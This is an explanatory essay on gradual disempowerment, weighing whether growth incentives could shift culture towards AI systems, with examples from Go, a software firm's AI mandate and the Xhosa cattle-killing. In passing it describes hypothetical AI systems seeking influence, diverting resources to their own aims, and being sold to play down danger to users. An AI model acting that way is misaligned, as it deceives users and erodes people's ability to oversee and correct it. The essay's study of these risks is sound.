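# How growth incentives could make culture favour AI systems, and whether the change could be reversed

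## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), gradual disempowerment means a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states. The term describes a loss that comes about without anyone seizing power, as AI systems take over work, decision-making and companionship that people used to provide. Culture here covers the beliefs, values, practices, tastes, art and media that people learn from one another. The cultural claim is that people who gain money, power or convenience by relying on AI systems will in time come to prefer and admire them, and that whole societies may end up with tastes and norms that suit AI systems better than they suit people.

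In an invented example, a secondary school cannot find enough tutors for pupils who fall behind in mathematics, so it buys an AI tutor, which costs less, answers at eleven at night and never loses patience. Nobody on the staff thinks it is better than a good teacher, but it is what the school can afford. Four years later, the tutors have taken other jobs, the pupils have learned to phrase their questions in the way the system handles best, and a mother whose son gets a student teacher instead of the AI tutor complains that the school is giving him second best. Her opinion developed because the school bought the AI tutor, without anyone having argued for it. She may also be right, since the AI tutor may be better by then.

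### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), and published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, cultures and states give people a fair amount of what they want. They call this "alignment", meaning only that the systems satisfy human wants, not that they are just. They argue that alignment has two supports. The first is that people steer the systems on purpose, by voting, boycotting, striking and criticising. The second is that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and more or less willing. This second support is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a culture that lacked it. If AI systems replace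 human labour and thought, both supports weaken together, because workers whom nobody needs cannot threaten anyone by striking.

The rest of the argument is that markets and governments already reward some things that hurt people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Problems in one area also spread to others, because a company that has grown rich on automation can buy influence over law and public opinion. If the economy, culture and the state all shift away from serving people, people end up unable to control resources or affect outcomes, and at the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. The claim about culture is that it has served people partly because ideas could not spread without living human communities to carry them, and that AI may end that dependence.

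*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the last step. It classes large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use what other people know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. Kulveit and colleagues agree that all earlier technologies worked like this, but they think AI could be the first to replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. Farrell and colleagues accept that more agent-like systems might come one day, but deny that scaling up large models will produce them. The two groups therefore disagree largely about where current AI development is leading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies a related premise, that AI progress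 continues without interruption. If progress stalled for a long time, people would keep many of the roles that the argument says they would lose.

### Earlier versions

This worry predates chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included the slow erosion of humanity's core values through evolutionary development. His 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* considered whether competition might favour beings that lack the traits people value most, including consciousness. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to a single firm in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). In his example, a car-battery maker raises its profit at each step as it replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its workers with robots, and finally replaces its chief executive too. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries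 that haul raw materials. If every firm did the same, the economy would keep growing without serving any human purpose. Alexander only half believed this scenario. He reasoned that companies are created to sell to people, or to other companies that do, so a closed loop of machines trading with machines would have to form by accident. He also expected superintelligence to arrive abruptly, before such an economy had time to grow.

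Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, focused on goals in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error finds whatever raises a measured number, but that number is seldom what people care about. It is easier to persuade voters than to help them work out how to vote, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Christiano argued that as machine learning widens the gap between pursuing measurable goals and pursuing what people care about, measurable targets come to steer society in place of human deliberation. He doubted that people would ever clearly agree that things had gone wrong, since many of them would be getting richer. He also described a sudden ending, caused by AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but the later argument does not depend on it. None of this work contained much of a theory of culture. *Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and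 colleagues, provided one, presented as a research programme rather than a warning.

### Culture as competing variants

The theory they drew on took mathematical form in two books, by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981) and Boyd and Richerson (1985). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* treats these books as the foundations of the field. A cultural variant is one of several competing versions of something people can adopt, such as a recipe, a greeting or a rule about whom one may marry. The stock of variants can evolve only if versions differ (variation), people pass them on by example, teaching or print (transmission), and some versions gain more adopters than others (selection, or differing success). A selection pressure is anything that makes one version gain more adopters or last longer.

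None of these conditions concerns human welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that a trait can spread through a population while lowering its carriers' biological fitness, because people learn from many adults besides their parents. A custom that leaves its followers with fewer children can still spread if its followers are impressive teachers.

Machines can enter at each of the three points, and the board game Go provides a measured example. Judged by a strong Go program, the quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have had a one in 10,000 chance of making one of its moves. The quality of human play then rose abruptly. Some of the rise came from copying, but Brinkmann and colleagues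 report that players also began to make moves unlike both the old human ones and AlphaGo's. The machine supplied new variants, and people selected the ones that helped them win. AI changed the culture of Go deeply without any obvious loss to the people in it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a case in which AI systems also pass on and choose between cultural variants, so that the variants that spread are those that are easy for machines to understand and transmit, or that benefit AI systems. People still play a part at present. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people also select AI systems, by training language models with their ratings and favouring one model over another. How much those choices still count would have to be measured.

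### What "drift" can mean

Cultural drift, in the loosest sense, is cumulative change that nobody chose as a whole. Authors in this field use the term for processes with quite different causes, which creates a lot of confusion.

In evolutionary theory, "drift" means change that happens by chance, without selection. If a hundred potters keep copying rim patterns from one another at random, a pattern that ten of them use has a one in ten chance of eventually becoming the only one left, even though it has no advantage over the others. Brinkmann and colleagues use the word in this sense.

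The economist Robin Hanson means something else in *Our Big Oops*, which is about norms that a person cannot easily change alone, such as how many children to have. He argues that three hundred years ago war, famine and disease tested the norms of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours replaced the cultures that failed. Since then those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into something close to a single world elite culture, while wealth and peace have let almost any norm survive. With so little variety and such weak selection, norms drift, partly at random and partly in a predictable direction, back towards inclinations that harder times had suppressed. Hanson expects this drift to lead to decline.

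The gradual disempowerment argument depends on strong selection. A growth incentive is a reward in profit, power, status or convenience for expanding output or influence faster than rivals. Where handing work to AI systems brings that reward, the firms and states that hand over more will expand. Others will imitate them or lose ground, and the attitudes that make handing over work feel normal will spread with the practice, even if nobody wants the end result.

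At least in principle, these causes should have different effects. Chance should move separate communities in different directions. Weak selection of the kind Hanson describes should operate where life is safe and rivals are few. Selection for growth should push many communities in the same direction, most strongly where competition is fiercest. The remedies also differ, since Hanson's diagnosis calls for more competition between cultures, which is roughly what someone worried about growth incentives would hope to restrain.

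*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) uses "drift" in a further sense, for a slow shift of outlook that people fail to notice as they deal repeatedly with AI. As evidence, it cites a 2025 experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew as people interacted with an AI system whose influence they did not recognise. This usage describes how a change appears to the people affected and leaves its cause open. The paper also points out that a few corporations and states hold the capital, computing power and data behind the leading models, and they can steer the change on purpose, so some of it may not be drift at all.

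### Four levels of preference

An AI-favouring preference is a taste, norm or belief that gives AI systems a role, trust, loyalty or resources that people would otherwise have had. Such preferences range from liking a machine-made song to leaving one's estate to a chatbot, so it helps to separate four levels.

The lowest level is what people consume. The pupils in the invented school work through exercises that an AI system wrote. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI-made material can crowd out human work at this level because it is cheap and tailored to each user.

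The next kind of displacement concerns whom people turn to for help, advice or company. Sahoo considers this kind the most profound, reasoning that people form and test their values by talking with others. But relying on an AI system need not be a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, holds that deferring to a model is not in itself disempowering or harmful.

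A third level is what earns people status or blame. At this level, a preference also puts pressure on people who don't share it, because others praise or blame them according to it. The mother's complaint is one example. Another would be a staffroom where a teacher who insists on marking by hand looks self-indulgent. Kulveit and colleagues observe that some people are already working to remove the stigma from romantic attachments to AI systems.

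The last level is what people believe AI systems are owed, such as legal standing, loyalty or a share of resources. The most extreme form of this belief is AI successionism, the view that it would be good, deserved, or inevitable and welcome for AI systems to replace humanity.

A change at one level is weak evidence of a change at another. For example, a pupil can use the AI tutor every day and despise it. Consumption figures are the easiest to collect, but they would rise for any cheap and useful product even if nobody's values changed. The stronger versions of the claim therefore need evidence about blame, admiration and belief.

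Sahoo thinks such evidence may never take the form of protest. People can see lost wages, but a culture that changes what they want also changes the standard by which they would object. Sahoo builds this into the definition of "memetic capture", which requires that people can no longer recognise the displacement. The point has some merit, but it makes an awkward definition, because contentment then counts as a symptom and hardly any observation could count against the claim. The definition also fits the present badly, since people who grew up under older norms are still around to notice the displacement, and Sahoo is evidently one of them. A researcher could also ask the mother at the school what she thought five years ago.

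### Degrees of loss and of return

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Human culture might flourish and yet become marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison is limited because conquest, not convenience, marginalised those cultures. They say relative disempowerment is not obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people much less able to correct a culture that was going wrong. In absolute disempowerment, people are plainly worse off because they struggle to meet basic needs or live among cultural products that they cannot understand and that work against them.

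Reversing a change can also mean three different things. The first is a return to the earlier behaviour. If the price of the AI tutor triples and the school hires people again, behaviour has returned, but parents may still regard human tutors as second best, and the school may switch back as soon as the price falls. The second is a return to the earlier norm, which happens only when parents and teachers again think well of human tutoring and say so. The third is regaining the practical ability to choose. This requires that trained tutors exist, that the school can afford them and that no rule or contract prevents the school from hiring them. It can be achieved even if everyone happily keeps using the AI tutor.

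That ability matters most for the claim of permanence, because people who keep it can correct whatever they come to see as a mistake. Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how people might lose it. If the collective system they have built becomes far more powerful than they are, it could stop them from reversing the changes, and almost everyone acting in the world, including AI systems, would not want the changes reversed.

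## Tracing how pressure for growth reaches tastes, norms and beliefs

People could lose the ability to correct their culture only if growth incentives first changed what they do, and then what they like and admire. Pressure for profit would affect taste through several steps, most of which researchers have argued for but not measured. Some of these steps can happen even if others don't. Advertising, for example, can change the attitudes of people who have never used an AI system.

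### Competition and the decision to adopt

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI systems decide on investments and suppliers. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but almost nothing comparable for machines that do the same job. States face similar pressure, because a government that leaves defence or economic planning to people may fall behind one that hands this work to AI. AI systems that replace officials also do not take bribes or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, as long as the government can control them.

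This link holds only if handing over work brings an advantage and there are rivals who would otherwise take it. The evidence for an advantage is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises trials in programming, in which developers with AI tools finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster, but experienced open-source developers in one large field study were 19 per cent slower. Some executives pushed for adoption before the question was settled. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not take up the tools. Belief in an advantage can therefore drive adoption for a while, although a firm paying for tools that slow it down should eventually notice.

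Tom Davidson, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the rivalry will be fierce enough. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that there are few large AI companies and leading states, that governments can regulate companies, and that leaders who deal with one another repeatedly can keep a bargain. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, is more pessimistic. He told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that every politician would promise to protect jobs but none would have a workable way to slow automation. Davidson's point fits the companies that build AI better than those that buy it, because a handful of developers might reach an agreement, while an industry with thousands of firms, such as haulage, would need a law.

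### Human skill once people expect automation

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for people ceasing to train for work they expect machines to take over. In an invented example, a court interpreter's course costs £30,000 and raises her earnings by £5,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six years, ignoring interest. If she expects a machine to replace her in four years, she won't enrol. She would make the same decision even if the machine then took fifteen years to arrive. When the courts later run short of interpreters, they have a good reason to buy the machine. Duvenaud expects investors to make the same calculation on a larger scale and stop funding universities, because automated alternatives will pay better.

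This link can change tastes by changing quality itself. If fewer people train and practise, the human version of a service gets worse, and those who come to prefer the AI version are judging it correctly. The mother who complained about the student teacher may be in this position.

The link would break if human skill stayed valuable alongside the machine. He and colleagues cite economic research in which automation raised demand for work that needs judgement, and they note that in programming, the people able to check AI output are still mainly the experienced ones. That should reward training, at least for those who can get the experience. People also learn difficult things for pleasure or status, as Go players do. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Duvenaud gives figures on this. A fair test would be whether enrolment falls fastest in trades that people expect machines to take over, before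 the machines can do the work.

### Cheap patience and the cost of abstaining

Few people have friends or teachers with unlimited time for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems can supply affection, patience and tuition in almost any quantity, so people will use them even where a single conversation is worse than one with a person. They add that societies need time to learn how to handle new technology. People became wary of spam and online radicalisation slowly and after some harm, and they may find it harder to become wary of a charming digital partner.

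An AI system's patience would change people's preferences if time with it replaced time with other people, or if people began to judge one another against it, so that a tired father explaining fractions in the evening seemed a poor substitute. A pupil who had no tutor before gains one without giving anything up. Preferences would also stay the same if people kept valuing human patience because it takes effort.

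Davidson suggests another brake, which is that people whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. This should work for harms that others can see, such as when a friend stops leaving the house. It would work less well for a mild loss that nearly everyone shared, since there would be hardly anyone better off to copy.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. If AI systems carry much of a society's conversation and entertainment, people who don't use them will find it harder to take part. The paper compares this with the legal system, which most people already need a lawyer to deal with. In another invented example, the letting agents in a town use AI systems that offer each flat to whoever replies first. A tenant who writes her own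 messages misses every flat, so she gets an AI system to reply for her, even if she hates having to.

Network effects therefore explain why people use AI systems better than they explain why people like them. They also don't apply everywhere, since a pupil's AI tutor doesn't teach any better when the neighbours have one too. AI systems could make it easier to live without using one, because a letting agent's system can answer a person's phone call as readily as a message from another machine, if the agent wants it to. The pressure to use AI would stay weak wherever firms kept such channels open, whether by choice or because the law required it.

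### Advertising and lobbying

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of work on law and public opinion as a precedent for companies buying influence over both. They observe that companies building AI already have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation. In this link, unlike the others, somebody intends the result, and the effort leaves budgets and lobbying records that opponents can look for.

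The link holds only if the spending changes what people think of AI systems in general, not just which brand they buy, and if opponents lack the means to answer. A reader who commented on Davidson's notes questions the second condition. The court of Louis XVI, the reader points out, read Voltaire despite his opinions because hardly any defender of the aristocracy was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, a group that funds one per cent of the material might still produce work about as engaging as its opponents', and it would win if people found its message more appealing.

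That is a good argument against the idea that volume alone decides which messages succeed. But it also implies that once everyone can produce witty messages, audiences will choose the ones they would like to be true. People who make their living from AI are likely to prefer messages that favour it.

### Beliefs that catch up with behaviour

This last tendency is central to the strongest version of the argument that Davidson could construct. He built it because he does not find the original paper convincing as it stands. In his scenario, about twenty companies make leading AI systems, several blocs of states compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the systems for sale. The systems are misaligned in a limited way, diverting resources to their own aims but not trying to seize power. Using them is still worthwhile, and anyone who refuses to do so falls behind.

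Davidson's main premise is that people like ideologies that make sense of their behaviour. Someone whose business depends on such a system comes to think it is fine for the system to pursue its own projects, even worthless ones. Others take up AI rights or successionism, or decide that they don't care what happens in twenty years. People also come to dislike AI systems that warn them where this is heading, and companies sell them systems that play down the danger. A minority still wants truthful systems, but the majority treats the minority's warnings as an attack on its own status.

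AI sceptics disapprove of the business, so they deploy less AI and found fewer AI companies, and their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Sceptics who do take part want to feel that they are acting sensibly, so they change their minds.

Sceptics can lose wealth share without anyone changing their mind. Suppose sceptics and enthusiasts each own half of a country's capital, and the sceptics' half grows by 4 per cent a year while the enthusiasts' grows by 8. After twenty years the sceptics own about 32 per cent of the total, and after fifty years about 13 per cent, although they are about seven times as rich as when they started. Most of the money then belongs to people whose views suit AI systems, but the balance of votes is unchanged if each side still has as many people as before. Unequal growth could be enough to change which films and schools get funding, but the enthusiasts would need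 converts to change anything decided by vote.

Conversion is the less certain part. Davidson gives no evidence for it, and people can justify their work to themselves in other ways. A translator who corrects machine output all day can tell herself that she has rent to pay, or that somebody else would take the job if she refused, without admiring the machine. Surveying the same people before and after they begin to profit from AI could show whether most of them convert or make excuses.

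Davidson found his own case more persuasive than he expected, but he still considers such a large change unlikely. Cultures often change radically because an older generation dies off, which he does not expect to happen here. He thinks fewer people will hold power than the scenario assumes, which would make agreement easier. He also thinks AI systems will have to be truthful where users can check them, and that this may make them more truthful where users can't. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Jan Kulveit replied that the argument works even with aligned systems, if "aligned" means roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves. Davidson disagreed, and separately objects that people would still hold the money and so decide what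 culture gets made.

### Growth for its own sake

Duvenaud made the broader claim to Wiblin that competition selects by default for beings that want growth for its own sake. The reasoning resembles the arithmetic about sceptics and enthusiasts. Anyone who spends part of a surplus on art or on making children laugh will grow more slowly than someone who puts all of it into expansion, so eventually the expanders own nearly everything.

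He also describes how such a priority might become a moral norm. In his example, a family has left the economy and lives in luxury on an acre of land. Other people, or the government, begin to regard the family as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings whom they consider more deserving.

Duvenaud attributes this preference for growth to "all evolutionary pressures", which is too strong. Cells that multiply without limit are cancerous, and bodies survive by using resources to suppress them. Duvenaud uses the same comparison to argue that a civilisation would have to keep using resources to police competitors who would otherwise consume its surplus. So the claim should hold where expansion continues to bring an advantage and nobody polices it. He acknowledges that this is speculative, calls himself an amateur in these subjects and invites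 sociologists and historians to do better. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, largely because he expects competition to prevail.

### Whether markets change what people value

Much of this depends on the more general premise that markets change people's preferences as well as serve them. Economists have usually taken preferences as given, but the economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions help to form them. Comparing whole societies is a poor way to test this, because societies that trade more also differ from others in many other ways.

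*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could take €10 or save the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus research animals that were due to die anyway, and participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46.0 per cent of those who decided alone took the money. In a second group, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed; 72.2 per cent of these sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market of nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76 per cent, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

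Bartling and colleagues saw that the comparison was flawed because the people who decided alone had done so once, whereas the traders had bargained over ten rounds. They therefore tested both deciding alone and trading, each once and over ten rounds. They also replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's operation. The table shows the share of participants willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

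| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

When the number of rounds was equal, the market made no detectable difference, whereas repetition made a large one. But the ten-round figures count each participant's least generous round, and ten rounds give ten chances to lapse. Counting each participant's median round instead lowers both figures to about 57 per cent, and behaviour did not on average get worse from one round to the next. Many participants kept to a high standard in some rounds but not in others, perhaps because a good choice felt like permission for a worse one. Bartling and colleagues found no evidence in either experiment that markets erode morals, but they stress that this does not show markets to be harmless.

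A single experimental design can mislead in either direction. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran all of them online with 18,123 participants. One design measured cheating by having people solve puzzles and report their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a random opponent. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize at a tedious slider task and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

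Across all the designs, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.086 standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the control condition about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. Four designs gave clear evidence of harm and one gave clear evidence of improvement. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear overall effect.

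These experiments give the premise only weak support. The participants were strangers who competed online for small sums, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of people who spend a career in one firm. The experiments also measured cheating and generosity, whereas the claim about AI concerns what people come to prefer and admire. Still, anyone who argues that growth incentives change values cannot treat the general effect of competition as settled, and has to show that values changed in the particular setting they are discussing.

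### A software company with a target

He and colleagues studied one such setting, a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. The company did not limit staff spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

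The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and colleagues' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. However, the tools were not assigned at random, and some other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain gains. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

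Code review changed more than any other working norm. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

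The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

In little more than a year, the share of changes reviewed by a colleague fell from nearly all to about two thirds. The original target covered only output, not review. The argument about growth incentives predicts this sort of sequence, at least for changes in what people do.

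It is much less clear that anyone's values changed. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than the others, and after the mandate they drew about 9 per cent more comments. Reviewers who had come to trust AI would presumably have examined its work less closely. A shortage of time explains the silent approvals at least as well as a change in values does. The change also did no obvious damage, since the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

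The company's records also leave out job satisfaction, mentoring and the value of the code produced. Mentoring matters because developers learn from reading one another's changes, so less thorough review might weaken the skills that people need to check AI systems. The logs can't show whether colleagues now admire a reviewer who reads every line or resent her for slowing them down. The records cover one enthusiastic firm with money to spend, and others may change more slowly. They end in April 2026, about two months before the deadline, which is too early to show whether reviewers would go back to reading closely once the pressure eased.

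## Testing the two safeguards: surviving communities and human spending

Even if growth incentives change what people admire, two safeguards might keep the change from harming them. An idea that ruins the people who hold it should run out of believers, and people with money can refuse to pay for ideas and products that harm them. Kulveit thinks the first safeguard has limited harmful ideas in the past but that AI could remove it. Davidson puts more trust in people's spending.

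### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit's main example comes from southern Africa. In 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said spirits had told her that if the Xhosa people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British colonisers. Most of the Xhosa obeyed. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today, and Kulveit argues that this is because it destroyed the community that believed it.

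*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), a history that draws on colonial archives and Xhosa-language accounts, gives the same two totals. It adds that about 85 per cent of adult men killed their cattle, and that at least another 40,000 people left home to look for food. Both totals are estimates. The cattle figure comes from a letter a colonial official wrote in January 1857, four months before the killing ended, and the death toll comes from a newspaper and a bishop. But Peires reached similar numbers independently.

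The causes were less simple than Kulveit's short version suggests. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived by ship in 1853, had already killed about 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500. The Xhosa had also lost a series of wars and much of their land, and a drought struck in the summer of 1855–56. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, calls lungsickness a necessary but not sufficient cause. The only chiefdom that took no part in the killing had herds that never caught the disease. But the Mfengu, allies of the colony, reportedly lost 90 per cent or more of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. Peires also dismisses the conspiracy theories that the chiefs were trying to start a war and that the British governor had tricked the Xhosa.

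The disease matters to Kulveit's argument because it made the belief seem to require little sacrifice at first. An owner who expected to lose his herd anyway gave up much less by killing it than the final disaster suggests.

The belief ended partly because believers died and partly because survivors gave it up when the dead failed to rise. It lasted through failed dates in August and November 1856 and in January and February 1857, until a final disappointment in May. Peires reckons that by then some 80 per cent of the Xhosa were dead or wandering in search of food. But at least as many people had left home as had died, and since most of the men had joined in, many of the survivors must have been former believers.

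Kulveit's account leaves out the second of these causes, which AI would not necessarily remove. A machine can keep repeating an idea after its believers are gone, but living people can still notice that the idea has failed them. This would be easier with a prophecy that named a date than with something like AI successionism, which doesn't predict anything by a particular date.

A single catastrophe also cannot show that culture generally weeds out harmful ideas. At most, it suggests that ideas that quickly do severe damage tend not to last. Ideas that do slower or milder harm can persist for centuries, and Kulveit himself says that the worst surviving ideologies have usually directed their harm at outsiders.

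### Why a second host matters

Kulveit explains the limit on harmful ideas with a trade-off from epidemiology, between a pathogen's deadliness and its spread. A pathogen that multiplies faster in the body may infect more people each day, but it also kills or immobilises its host sooner. Suppose a mild strain infects 0.2 people a day for ten days, a harsher one 0.5 a day for six days, and the deadliest 0.8 a day for two days. Each patient then infects 2, 3 and 1.6 others respectively, so the deadliest strain infects the most people per day but the fewest in total. Kulveit contrasts covid, which most patients survived, with Ebola, which kills a large share of its victims quickly and spreads poorly. The comparison is rough because the two diseases also spread differently, covid through the air and Ebola mainly through body fluids.

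The trade-off stops protecting people when the pathogen lives mainly in another species. Some hantaviruses live in mice, which they hardly harm, but kill many of the people who catch them. Those people seldom infect anyone else, so their deaths make almost no difference to the spread of the virus. Kulveit fears that AI systems could do for harmful ideas what mice do for these viruses. Once AI systems can store, rewrite and pass on an idea, it could survive however much it harms people.

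As an invented example, suppose a belief is appealing enough to gain 5 per cent more followers a year, but the communities that hold it lose 8 per cent of their members a year through early deaths and departures. Its following shrinks by 3 per cent a year, so 1,000 followers become about 540 after twenty years. Now suppose AI systems recommend the belief so widely that it gains another 6 per cent a year, however much harm it does. Although the belief is just as harmful as before, its following now grows by 3 per cent a year, and 1,000 followers become about 1,800 after twenty years.

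However, the same machines might do as much for a harmless belief with the same appeal.

| Yearly growth | Harmful belief | Harmless belief |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | −3% | +5% |
| People and machine copying | +3% | +11% |

The harmless belief is 8 points ahead in both rows. If the two beliefs compete for the same followers, the harmful one's share still shrinks, although it no longer dies out by itself. It would win only if AI systems favoured it over the harmless one by more than 8 points.

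Being harmless gives a belief less of an advantage if most copies no longer involve people. Suppose AI systems hold 90 of every 100 copies, and those 90 grow by 6 per cent a year. If the belief is harmful, the ten copies held by people shrink by 3 per cent, and the total grows by 5.1 per cent. If it is harmless, those ten grow by 5 per cent, and the total grows by 5.9 per cent. The advantage of being harmless is then 0.8 percentage points instead of 8. This is closer to the case of the mice, and it would require AI systems to exchange ideas largely among themselves. For now they write mostly for human readers, though their writing can end up in the training data for later systems.

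### Whether such ideas would hurt people

Harming people gives an idea no advantage in these numbers. A hantavirus doesn't spread further by killing a hiker, and a belief can spread among AI systems without affecting people. Kulveit's argument therefore predicts that an idea's success will have little to do with human welfare, which is a weaker conclusion than predicting that successful ideas will be bad for people. Such ideas could still be a serious problem wherever people and AI systems compete for the same land or electricity.

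Kulveit does not regard mass self-destruction as the most likely outcome either. He expects successful ideas to be those that persuade people to spend resources on spreading them through AI systems. Selection can favour such ideas, but their dependence on human spending also limits the damage. For example, a movement whose members give a tenth of their salaries to pay for computing power, so that AI preachers can recruit more members, will grow faster if its members keep their jobs than if they starve. As long as people own what the movement needs, it is more likely to drain their resources steadily than to cause a collapse.

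Social media raises another doubt about Kulveit's claim. A post can reach millions of strangers whatever happens to the people who first believed it, and printed books could outlive their readers centuries ago. If it were so dangerous for ideas to spread regardless of what happens to their believers, some of the damage should already be visible. However, social media tests only a mild version of the claim, because a social network still needs living people to write, read and share, whereas AI systems could go on without them. Evidence that ideas had become more harmful since people began using social media would support Kulveit, though researchers would have to separate that effect from everything else that changed in the same years.

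Ideas that do well among AI systems may also fail to spread among people, just as most animal viruses never infect humans. A phrase that language models tend to repeat could be gibberish to a human reader. Machines might then develop a very strange culture of their own while human culture stayed much the same. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for answers that people like, so the ideas that appeal to AI systems and to people probably overlap a good deal. The extent of the overlap depends largely on how well AI systems can change people's minds.

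### Wealthy people and what they want

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts part of Kulveit's case. He grants that AI would make it much easier for an ideology in favour of human extinction to flourish, because groups that produced it would no longer destroy their own means of production. But he expects it to fail for lack of customers, because people have strong instincts not to die and, he thinks, will own enormous wealth. He applies the same reasoning to culture that AI systems make for one another. If people can see that it is bad for them, he expects them to pay for AI systems that serve them better.

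Kulveit replies that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture. He thinks culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it also influences what they buy. In an invented example, a retired engineer has £2 million and has talked to an AI companion every evening for ten years. Nobody can take his money, but the conversations have convinced him to spend it on computing power to keep the companion running instead of leaving it to his grandchildren, as he had always intended.

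Kulveit gives the example of Elon Musk. He claims that Musk's views are influenced by anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have little income besides what their posts earn, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are. Kulveit gives no evidence that these accounts changed Musk's mind rather than telling him what he already thought. Davidson answers that ideas harmful to Musk have probably reduced his influence, and that an idea that kept him on his phone all day would not spread for long. He adds that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences.

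Another participant in the discussion doubts that ownership gives people this control, since people already own the companies that produce clickbait. A shareholder may dislike everything such a company publishes, but if she sells her shares, someone else will buy them and the company will go on competing for attention. The owners therefore have only formal control, and what the company does depends mostly on competition.

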